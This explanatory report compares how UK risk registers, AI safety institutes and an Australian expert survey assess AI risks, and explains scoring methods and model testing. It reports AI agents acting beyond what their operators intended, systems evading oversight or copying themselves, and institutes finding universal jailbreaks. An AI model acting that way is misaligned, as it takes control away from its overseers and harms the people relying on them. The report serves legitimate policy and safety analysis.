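# Why governments and AI safety institutes reach different conclusions about the same AI risks

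## The bodies that assess AI risks and the documents they publish

Several parts of government assess the risks of advanced AI. Emergency planners list AI in national risk registers, intelligence and cyber agencies write threat assessments, science advisers draw up scenarios, and strategy writers decide where AI ranks among the dangers to the country. Since 2023, several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. These bodies often disagree about how likely a harm is, who or what would cause it, and what to do about it. Most of the institutes belong to the same governments as the planners and agencies they seem to contradict.

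In a typical case from February 2026, a British parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office, which publishes the UK's National Risk Register, whether the next edition would include AI loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. The minister who replied, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not answer yes or no. He wrote that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, which builds slowly over years, unlike an acute risk, which is a sudden event that needs an emergency response. He then pointed to a separate AI risk register in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

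Loss of control therefore appears on only one of the government's two lists. The two departments may disagree about that risk, but Jarvis's answer doesn't establish that they do. He described the national register as a set of scenarios chosen to inform emergency preparedness, and DSIT's as a survey of the full spectrum of AI risks to the UK. He gave no likelihood for loss of control from either register.

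### Who writes what, and for whom

The authors differ in the decision they serve, and most of the other differences follow from that.

| Author | What the author has to decide | Main readers | Usual period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planners | Which emergencies the country should prepare for, and on what scale | Departments, emergency services, local authorities | A few years for acute risks, longer for chronic ones |
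| Intelligence and cyber agencies | Which actors threaten the country, what they intend and what they can do | Ministers, commanders, people who defend networks | One to a few years |
| Science advisers | Which futures a policy should be able to survive | Ministers and senior officials | Five years or more |
| Strategy writers | Which threats get money and attention first | The government itself, legislators, allies, rivals | Several years, up to a decade |
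| Safety institutes | What a given model can do, and how well its safeguards hold | Officials and the model's developer | The current model and the next few |

AI safety institutes are the only bodies in the table that start with a model. The others start with a country and ask what might harm it. Emergency planners have to rate AI on the same scale as floods and pandemics, whereas an institute mostly compares a model with other models or with people doing the same task. An institute's test results can also be out of date within months, while a risk register stays in use until its next edition.

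The UK and American institutes are both part of government departments. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of DSIT, the ministry that keeps the AI risk register Jarvis mentioned. Its staff describe their mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so they advise the people who make the decisions. The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Commerce Department. Its relationship to the rest of the government was changing in late 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. That same month President Trump also made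 Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar", with the job of coordinating the policy of keeping the United States ahead in AI.

### The institutes and their changing names

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute the same month. A year later the two countries formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea (AI Security Institute, 2026). The network, which does not include China, held its first meeting in San Francisco.

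The UK institute, the US institute and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names between February and December 2025. The UK replaced it with "Security" in February. The US seems to have settled on a name very late. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the planned name still included "safety" at the end of May. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). "AI safety institute" is still the common term for bodies of this kind.

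The American body has since changed its name again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the title of its official NIST page. The background is Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Under the order, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law allows, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). NIST most likely made the change between 29 September and 12 October, when Reuters used the new name.

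In most writing on AI risk, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. In the order, however, SI includes everything under the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An American document on "SI risks" from late 2026 may therefore be about ordinary software, and its use of the term doesn't show how advanced its authors think AI has become.

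The remit has hardly changed, at least as written. NIST (2025) introduced CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, and the current page repeats that sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". It also repeats, almost word for word, the first duties on the 2025 list, which SSTI, a US non-profit that follows science policy, reprinted at the time. The partner for standards work is now "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

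The American centre's remit matters more here than its name. Its job is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess rivals' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. Loss of control is not on the list, although "such as" leaves room for it. UK AISI's tasks include work on alignment and control (methods for making AI systems pursue the intended goals, and for containing them if they don't). If British publications cover loss of control more than American ones do, the difference may reflect these remits rather than what the testers believe.

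The two bodies also differ a good deal in resources. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, CAISSI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. No statute establishes the centre yet, though a House committee passed a bill in June that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the halt was either partial or short, since NIST lists several documents under the CAISSI name, including guidance on handling incidents during training and a draft on measuring uplift.

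### From what a model can do to how much harm it will cause

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means available. It is one of several terms that risk documents use often but not always consistently, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose that a hundred people in some country try each year to make a poison at home, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding with textbooks and a search engine. Suppose also that a success kills ten people on average. A new AI model then triples each person's chance, to three in a thousand. The expected harm in a year is

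attempts × chance of success per attempt × deaths per success,

which comes to 100 × 0.001 × 10 = 1 death without the model and 3 deaths with it. The likelihood of at least one success in the year rises from about 10% to about 26%. The impact, ten deaths for each success, stays where it was.

The tripling is the uplift, and it is the part an institute can hope to measure. In a country where only one person a year makes the attempt, the same model gives the same uplift, but the yearly likelihood of a success rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a planner could reasonably spend the money on flood protection instead. The two countries differ in their threat model, the account of who causes the harm, by what steps and against whom. If the attackers were a state laboratory whose chemists need no help, instead of amateurs, the uplift would fall to almost nothing, but the danger might be far greater.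 Capability is thus a property of the model, given a certain amount of effort in eliciting it, whereas risk also depends on the people who have the model and everything that stands in their way.

In practice, tests usually focus on what models can do. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI, whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best model was right about 67% of the time. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

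The first result gives some indication of how much chemistry the models know, and the second is bad news about their safeguards. Neither measures uplift, which requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. FedScoop defines uplift as help beyond what the user already knows, which will usually give a larger figure than counting only help beyond what the user could have looked up. A score of 67% also doesn't show how likely an attack is. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, seemed content to leave that judgement to the government, telling FedScoop that it has to do the analysis and make the policy decisions.

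### Different answers, or different questions

Many published conclusions about AI that seem to conflict can both be true. An institute might find that a model triples an amateur's chance of making a poison, while a risk register lists the same likelihood of a chemical attack as before. Both are right if hardly anyone tries, or if most attempts fail at a step where the model doesn't help.

Two assessments conflict only if they consider the same harm, threat model and period, and make the same assumptions about safeguards. For example, if an intelligence agency says a lone amateur is unlikely to carry out a poisoning within two years, and a science adviser considering the same scenario says it is likely, at least one of them has misjudged the risk. Similarly, if two institutes test the same version of a model on the same task with equal effort but report different abilities, at least one has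 misjudged them.

Sorting the cases this way has a weakness, because the choice of question can itself reflect a judgement about the risk. Emergency planners who leave loss of control out of a register of acute scenarios might think it very unlikely, too slow to count as an emergency, or too vague to plan for. The first reason is a view about likelihood, and it could contradict DSIT's view even if neither department wrote down a number. When two documents address different questions, readers should therefore hold off on concluding that they disagree, and then ask why each body chose its question.

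### Four explanations and what would count for each

Evidence, method, incentives or strategic signalling could explain any difference that remains. These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers can look for observations that favour one over another.

The evidence explanation is that these bodies reach different conclusions because they have different information. An intelligence agency reads intercepted messages that an institute never sees, an institute tests a model before its release, and a risk register may be published before either has reported its findings. If this explanation is correct, the differences should shrink when the bodies share their evidence, and the later of two documents should usually be closer to the newest findings. Differences that remain after the bodies have shared all their evidence count against this explanation.

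Method covers the rules for turning evidence into a conclusion: which scenario to score, what baseline to use, how much proof to require, and which words to use for which probabilities. If method causes the gap between two assessments, the gap should remain after the evidence is shared and close when one author applies the other's rules to the same facts. If planners also handle other slow-moving dangers the way they handle AI, the cause is probably their method and has little to do with AI.

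Incentives are what an author stands to gain or lose by a conclusion, in budget, standing, political favour or access to companies' models. They can bias a judgement without anyone lying. A conclusion that changes when the minister, the director or the funding changes, while the evidence and rules stay the same, suggests such bias. Errors that consistently favour the author would also suggest it. The American renamings provide only a weak natural experiment, because the models improved enormously over the same period.

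Strategic signalling means publishing or wording an assessment to influence rivals, allies, companies or voters. It differs from incentives because it can change the published text without changing what the writers privately believe. The best evidence would be a confidential version with different conclusions, not just different details, but outsiders rarely see one. They can check whether the timing of publication follows summits and negotiations, and whether a government that publicly ranks a threat first also spends money on it.

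The four overlap, and they are hardest to separate when it comes to an institute's remit. When politicians tell an institute to concentrate on demonstrable risks, its staff see the instruction as a matter of method and test for cyber and chemical capabilities because that is their job. The politicians may have had an incentive to leave out speculative dangers, or they may have thought that a small centre should measure what it can. The published tests would look the same either way, so the evidence that could settle the question is in how the remit was set.

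## How national risk registers score AI threats

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document in which the government rates the most serious risks to the country by likelihood and impact. The current edition, published on 14 July 2026, has 95 entries, including pandemics, floods and attacks on the water supply, according to the government's companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). AI appears in the register mostly as something that makes other risks worse, largely because of how the government scores risks.

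### From a danger to a score

Officials first ask experts in government, universities and industry which risks belong on the list. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes the aim as a representative set of risks, rather than a complete one, that can serve as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning. Emergency services have to be ready for mass casualties or a long power cut, whatever the cause. Each risk then gets an owner, usually a department, which has to assess it.

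The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the 2026 scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The likelihood score applies to a flood of that size, so it is much lower than the chance of a flood somewhere in the country.

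For accidents and natural hazards, the risk's owner uses data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, the period is two years because these threats can change much faster. For these risks, officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine all three into a single percentage. AI most directly affects capability, which is the part of the assessment that a safety institute's tests could inform.

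Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, people's behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The owner scores each from 0 to 5 and combines the scores into one number. The table gives the likelihood bands and some of the impact indicators from the 2025 register. A risk gets separate scores for likelihood and impact, so a row in the table doesn't describe a single risk.

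| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both scales are roughly logarithmic, which lets planners put a rail accident and a pandemic on the same chart but can hide large changes in risk. If AI triples the chance of an attack from 6% to 18%, the likelihood score stays at 4. The impact scale also has a maximum of 5, so an event that kills 2,000 people gets the same score as one that kills two million.

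Next, experts from industry, charities, universities and government review the assessment. They can add information, point out uncertainty and help resolve inconsistent impact scores, but the owner remains responsible for the result. Each score has a confidence rating, which the published register shows as lines extending from a dot on the chart.

### What the public version leaves out

The government groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots each group at the average of its members' scores, instead of publishing a separate score for each risk. Suppose one attack scores 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and another scores 1 and 5. The published dot would sit at 3 for both, which describes neither attack. If AI raised the likelihood of one scenario in a group of five by a whole band, the dot would move by a fifth of a band, which an outsider could easily miss.

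The wording can mislead too. The 2025 register labels the 5–25% band "highly unlikely", a term from the probability yardstick used by British intelligence analysts. The guide to the 2026 edition calls the same band "High" when it gives the likelihood of a pandemic. Both labels are reasonable, since 5–25% is low for an everyday event and high for a national catastrophe, but readers may remember only the label and not the percentage. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, describes a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as both having "a high likelihood of occurring", though under the 2025 labels both would be "highly unlikely".

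### AI as a chronic risk

None of the 89 risks in the 2025 register is an AI event. As Jarvis noted, AI is among the register's chronic risks, none of which has a score. The government discusses AI in a short passage on these risks, where it mentions misinformation and the danger that poor handling of AI could make the economy less competitive. It also says that advances in AI have implications for both chronic and acute risks.

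The government says it keeps chronic risks out of the main list so that the register is usable for emergency responders, and because ordinary probability and impact scores are less effective for systemic, enduring risks. It treats climate change and antimicrobial resistance the same way as AI, and chronic risks last appeared in the 2020 edition. This favours the explanation that AI is left out because of the register's method, since the planners apply the same general rule to other slow-moving dangers.

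The rule can't explain everything, however. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science designed a new method for it, which involved reviewing the literature, running workshops about possible futures, and mapping how chronic and acute risks might affect each other. They gave no likelihood or impact scores, so they didn't need to fit AI into a two-year or five-year event.

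The four-page entry on AI still doesn't mention loss of control, although it concentrates on frontier models. It covers biased decisions, corrupted training data, privacy, fraud, child abuse material, disinformation, job losses, lower income tax receipts and energy use. A diagram links AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and includes a note that frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons. In the longer term, the analysts say, an arms race between countries could make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

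The analysis may omit loss of control because it is for businesses and emergency planners, who can do little about a model escaping from its developer. The separate AI register at DSIT does include loss of control. Old evidence could also have contributed to the omission, since half of the AI entry's 14 footnotes cite work from 2023, before AI agents that work alone for hours were in wide use. The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, and whether it includes loss of control will be a fair test of the old-evidence explanation.

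### The cyber scenarios of 2026

The 2026 register links AI more closely to acute risks. Under the guide's method, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in acute events and make them worse. The Cabinet Office's announcement of the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), connects AI's growing sophistication and spread with three new cyberattack scenarios.

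Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes three cyberattack scenarios. In the first, attackers steal data from data centres that house many customers' servers. Recovery takes days to weeks, and restoring all the information could take years. In the second, an attacker releases destructive malware in the systems that run a water company's equipment. The company can no longer see or control what its equipment is doing, and recovery could take several months. In the third, an attack on police systems compromises investigations and prosecutions, endangers staff and cuts off access to intelligence.

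All three scenarios have a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and a "moderate" impact. The 2025 register gave the same ratings to cyberattacks on infrastructure as a combined risk. So AI made officials more interested in these attacks without visibly raising the score. AI may still have affected the risk, but the scenarios are new and the bands are wide, so a change would be hard to detect.

The scores also don't show how much of the likelihood comes from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a way to work this out. For each scenario, modellers estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. They do this first for a baseline with little or no AI, then compare the AI case with it. If the water scenario had a baseline of 6% and a current likelihood of 20%, AI would account for most of the risk, yet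 the register would score both as 4. Someone deciding whether to regulate AI models would need the baseline to see how much risk AI adds, but emergency planners can work without it because they need to restore the water supply whether a person or an AI wrote the malware.

Loss of control is almost certainly missing from the 2026 list. The 2025 edition has no such entry, and the government counts seven new risks in 2026. The additions it has named are enough to fill that number:

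- interference in democracy
- cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water and policing
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a failure of digital resilience
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- damage to the gas network

The guide doesn't name loss of control among the most significant risks either. The classified assessment could still contain it.

### Why loss of control fits the format badly

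To give a risk a likelihood, planners need an event that either happens or doesn't within the period. Many effects of AI aren't events of this kind. AI will almost certainly change some people's jobs in the next five years, but a likelihood score of 5 wouldn't help planners, because the uncertainty is about how many jobs will change and how fast.

Loss of control might be sudden, though. In September, the UK's AI minister told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended several times over the summer (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had all reported such incidents. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government was preparing for serious incidents with autonomous agents. It warned that a major one "could play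 out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to respond to, which describes an acute risk. The Cabinet Office also publishes the register, so it is preparing for a kind of AI emergency that its own register doesn't list, as far as outsiders can tell.

A lack of precedent makes scoring harder. For floods, officials can use records to decide which variations are too unlikely to include. There are no records of AI systems escaping human control on a large scale, so the worst plausible case could be a few days of disruption or something far more severe, depending on whom the officials ask. But planners score other events that have no precedent. The 2025 register gives a likelihood above 5% to a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies. The pandemic scenario in the 2026 edition includes "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. Infosecurity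 Magazine reports that the new digital outage risk has a likelihood of 1% to over 25% and an impact ranging from moderate to catastrophic. If the government can publish such a wide range for a digital outage, uncertainty alone is a weak reason to leave out loss of control.

A better reason is that AI can cause emergencies the register already lists. Its entry for power cuts, for example, also covers those caused by an AI system. If planners added an AI version of each risk, they would count many of the same emergencies twice. This cause-agnostic approach works as long as the cause makes little difference to the response. After a storm, engineers can repair the lines and switch the power back on. If an AI agent still had access to the grid, they would first have to find it and shut it out, perhaps while it was disrupting other services. The National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI are now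 working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which suggests that officials doubt whether the general plans are enough.

It's also unclear which scoring rules would apply. Malicious risks are assessed over two years, with an analysis of the attacker's intent. If an AI system escapes control by accident, nobody intended the harm, so the five-year period for non-malicious risks would seem to fit. But the system might hide from the people looking for it, as an attacker would. The general problem of definition was still unsolved in November 2026, when *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed defining harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in the UK's approach.

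### An Australian attempt to fill in the scores

Comparison with other countries is limited where they lack a similar official list. Australia had no national risk assessment in September 2025, according to *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. The ANU National Security College's *Australian Attitudes to National Security, Risk and Resilience* (2026) includes a risk matrix, but it is based on surveys of what the public expects and fears, whereas the UK's matrix is based on estimates by officials and their experts.

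In 2025, the Australian charity Good Ancestors applied the UK method to AI in Australia. Its *AI Legislation Stress Test*, with Greg Sadler as lead author and Luke Freeman as co-author, surveyed 64 experts on five threats. The experts judged how likely each threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be if it occurred, and whether the government's current measures were adequate.

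The Strategist's article gives a likelihood of 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities, meaning that AI models make it easier for people to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons such as bioweapons. For loss of control, it gives 10–20%. These ranges are less precise than they look because the experts chose from the yardstick's verbal categories, such as "realistic probability", which stands for 40–50%. The published likelihoods are median categories, so they don't show the considerable disagreement among the experts.

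Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, reports the spread of the experts' answers. The middle column of the table shows how many experts put the chance of at least moderate harm at 55% or more. The last column shows how many expected at least 41 deaths, 81 casualties or A$200 million in costs if the threat occurred.

| Threat | Harm likely within five years | High impact if it occurs |
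|---|---|---|
| Agents that fail or fabricate results | 71% | 48% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

Almost a fifth of the experts thought that harm from loss of control was more likely than not, while the median expert put the probability at 10–20%. Fifty-four percent expected the harm to be catastrophic if it occurred. The experts generally considered the less likely threats more severe, but agents that exceed their authority were an exception.

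That exception matters for comparisons with the UK. Good Ancestors defines loss of control as an AI system escaping human control, for example through self-replication or self-improvement. It puts an agent that breaks into a database to finish its task in a separate category, agents that exceed their authority. The British government's October announcement defines loss of control more broadly, as autonomous systems evading human oversight, which could cover some cases from both categories. Even if the experts were right, the Australian figure of 10–20% may therefore be too low for the risk the UK is now preparing for.

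The makeup of the expert group could have pushed the figures the other way. The study's press release, Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), describes them as experts in AI and public policy from universities, law firms and AI labs. Good Ancestors says their expertise also covered cybersecurity, national security and law. Neither account explains how the organisers found them, how many people they approached or how many declined. Good Ancestors helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, and the study recommends an Australian AI Act. People who already worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey from such a group, so the results can't be generalised to all Australian experts.

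In the UK, departments with access to classified information produce the scores and outside experts challenge them, whereas in the Australian study experts produced the scores. That doesn't make the experts' scores wrong. The organisers published their definitions and scenarios so that government agencies could repeat the exercise with people they chose.

A larger, more recent survey offers only partial support. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), researchers there and at MIT FutureTech, a US research group, surveyed 272 experts and found that AI is a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. The two surveys aren't fully independent, because Alexander Saeri of MIT FutureTech contributed to the Australian study.

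### Two years or five

The Australian study used five years for every threat. Under the UK rules, dangerous capabilities would be a malicious risk with a two-year period, since the harm comes from people who use AI to attack others. To compare the figures, one can assume that the chance of the event is the same every year. If P₅ is the probability over five years, the probability over two is

P₂ = 1 − (1 − P₅)^(2/5).

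If the risk is the same each year, a five-year probability of 10% converts to a two-year probability of 4.1%. The chance of avoiding the event is 90% over five years, which implies about 97.9% for each year and 95.9% over two years. A five-year probability of 20% converts to a two-year probability of 8.5%.

| Threat | Over five years | UK score | Over two years | UK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 40–50% | 5 | 18–24% | 4 |
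| Loss of control | 10–20% | 4 | 4–9% | 3 or 4 |

Much of the difference between the Australian experts' 40–50% and British officials' 5–25% disappears once both figures cover two years, so comparing them directly would exaggerate how much more worried the Australians were. Dangerous capabilities then fall from the top band to the one where the UK government put its new cyber scenarios. Loss of control would keep its score of 4 if officials treated it as an accident, but might drop to 3 if they treated it as a malicious threat.

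Assuming a constant yearly chance is probably wrong for AI, because the models keep improving. Narayan cited UK AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If the yearly risk of losing control doubled each year, most of the risk would fall near the end of the five years, and a five-year probability of 10–20% would correspond to only about 1–2% over the first two. A fast-growing risk assessed over a short period can therefore keep a low score until shortly before it becomes serious. The UK now updates its assessments more often, which helps, but preparations that take four years would still start too late.

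### Any serious harm or one severe scenario

Different thresholds for harm make the comparison even harder. The Australian experts estimated the chance of at least "moderate" harm, which the study defines as starting at about nine deaths or A$20 million in costs. On the UK scale, nine deaths count as "limited", and "moderate" starts at 41. A single large cyberattack carried out with some help from an AI model could pass the Australian threshold on cost alone. A high probability for dangerous capabilities is therefore less surprising than it sounds, and is compatible with a much lower probability for a bioweapon attack.

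The Strategist's article concludes that losing control of AI is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, but the similar scores are based on different thresholds for harm. The UK gives a pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years and a catastrophic impact, where the percentage is the chance of the catastrophic scenario itself. The Australian score for loss of control combines the chance of reaching a low threshold, at least nine deaths or A$20 million in costs, with a separate judgement about how bad the harm would be.

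How much this matters depends on how often the smaller harms occur. Suppose there is a 15% chance of some harm above the threshold. If nine in ten such harms would be catastrophic, the catastrophic scenario has a likelihood of 13.5% and keeps its score of 4. If only one in ten would be, the likelihood is 1.5% and the score is 3. The median expert expected a catastrophe, which favours the higher figure. But 54% is the share of experts who expected one, so it can't be used as the share of harms that would be catastrophic.

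To get a number that belongs on the UK matrix, the organisers would have had to describe one severe event and ask for its probability. For example, they could have asked how likely it is that an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory and disables hospital computers across the country for a month.

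## How safety institutes turn model tests into findings about risk

Safety institutes rarely publish the probability of a harm, so someone else, often the government department responsible for the risk, has to work out what their test results mean for the country. UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, illustrates how an institute gets from a general worry about cyberattacks to a published finding.

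### One test from start to finish

An institute first has to decide which abilities to test. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says the institute looks for the risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially in areas such as national security where government has special expertise. The institute then tries to map the steps by which someone could cause the harm with a model's help, and tests the abilities those steps require.

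For cyberattacks, the institute built two kinds of task. The smaller ones are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. These test one skill at a time, but a real attacker may have to complete dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, or cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the 32 steps it takes to get from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network.

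A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. The institute estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that staff timed human experts on over a third of the smaller tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the smaller tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have done them.

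Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They adjust the instructions, give the model software tools and set a computing budget, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. Testers can make a model look better than it is if they tune their set-up on the same tasks they later report results on. NAAIMES, the international network of institutes, therefore suggests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers tune on 70–80% of the tasks and keep the rest for the final result.

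Scoring is easy when the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the simulated network, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps. Written answers to science questions are harder to score, so another AI model usually grades them using a marking scheme from experts, and staff check its grades against human ones.

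The institute drafts its report, including the headline statements it expects to make, before it gets access to a model. This saves time and leaves staff less room to pick a convenient interpretation afterwards. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once it has access to the network. "At least" reflects the fact that the model was still making progress as it approached the token limit, and "weakly defended" reflects a simulated company with no security staff, where the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

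### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the quickest tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI has one set for chemistry and one for biology, each with over 280 open-ended questions. Experts with PhDs or similar experience score 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. The institute plans to finish an automated round like this within two weeks, and to move on to slower tests with human experts if the results are worrying. As with the DualChem questions, a high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner would know what to ask or could carry out the answer in a laboratory.

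A simulated network is a fairly realistic setting for testing cyberattacks, because real attacks also take place on computers. Biology has no equivalent, so to measure uplift, researchers have to run a human uplift study, in which they put people in a laboratory and give the model to only half of them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that mimic making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. Pooling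 all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Computer-based tests had suggested that models would help much more. METR (2026), a research non-profit, notes that one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. UK AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the trial's result surprised many experts.

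These findings are compatible, since writing a good plan is only part of making a virus. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the most relevant evidence for a planner worried about amateurs with a home laboratory, but it tested old models. Participants struggled with one task partly because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, which newer models may do less often. AISI also reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. That could be because the model helped, or because keen participants ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success in growing cells, the only task where they checked for one.

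Uplift studies can also measure the wrong thing once models improve, because they test how much a model helps a person rather than what it can do alone. UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people to carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly insignificant effects among 157 participants, nearly all of whom failed the harder attacks with or without AI. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026, and by the time the paper was published in late May, Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones without human help.

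### The Frontier AI Trends Report and what came after

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI combined two years of tests on more than 30 models. The staff usually repeated each task ten times per model, and they left the models anonymous because they wanted to describe trends and not rank companies. These were the main results as of December 2025:

- **Cyber:** The best models completed 50% of apprentice-level tasks, up from under 9% in late 2023.
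- **Chemistry and biology:** Models scored up to 60% higher than experts on open-ended questions, and almost 90% higher on questions about fixing failed experiments.
- **Autonomy:** Models completed over 40% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. On simplified versions of the tasks an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, success rose from under 5% to over 60%.
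- **Safeguards:** The institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested.

In the safeguards tests, experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours to jailbreak another, released six months later. The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The comparison covers only two models and only biological misuse, which companies defend against unusually well, and some other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may no longer be a good measure of how hard a system is to attack.

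The cyber results went out of date within months.

| Measure | December 2025 report | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyber tasks | First model to complete any | 73% success (April 2026) |
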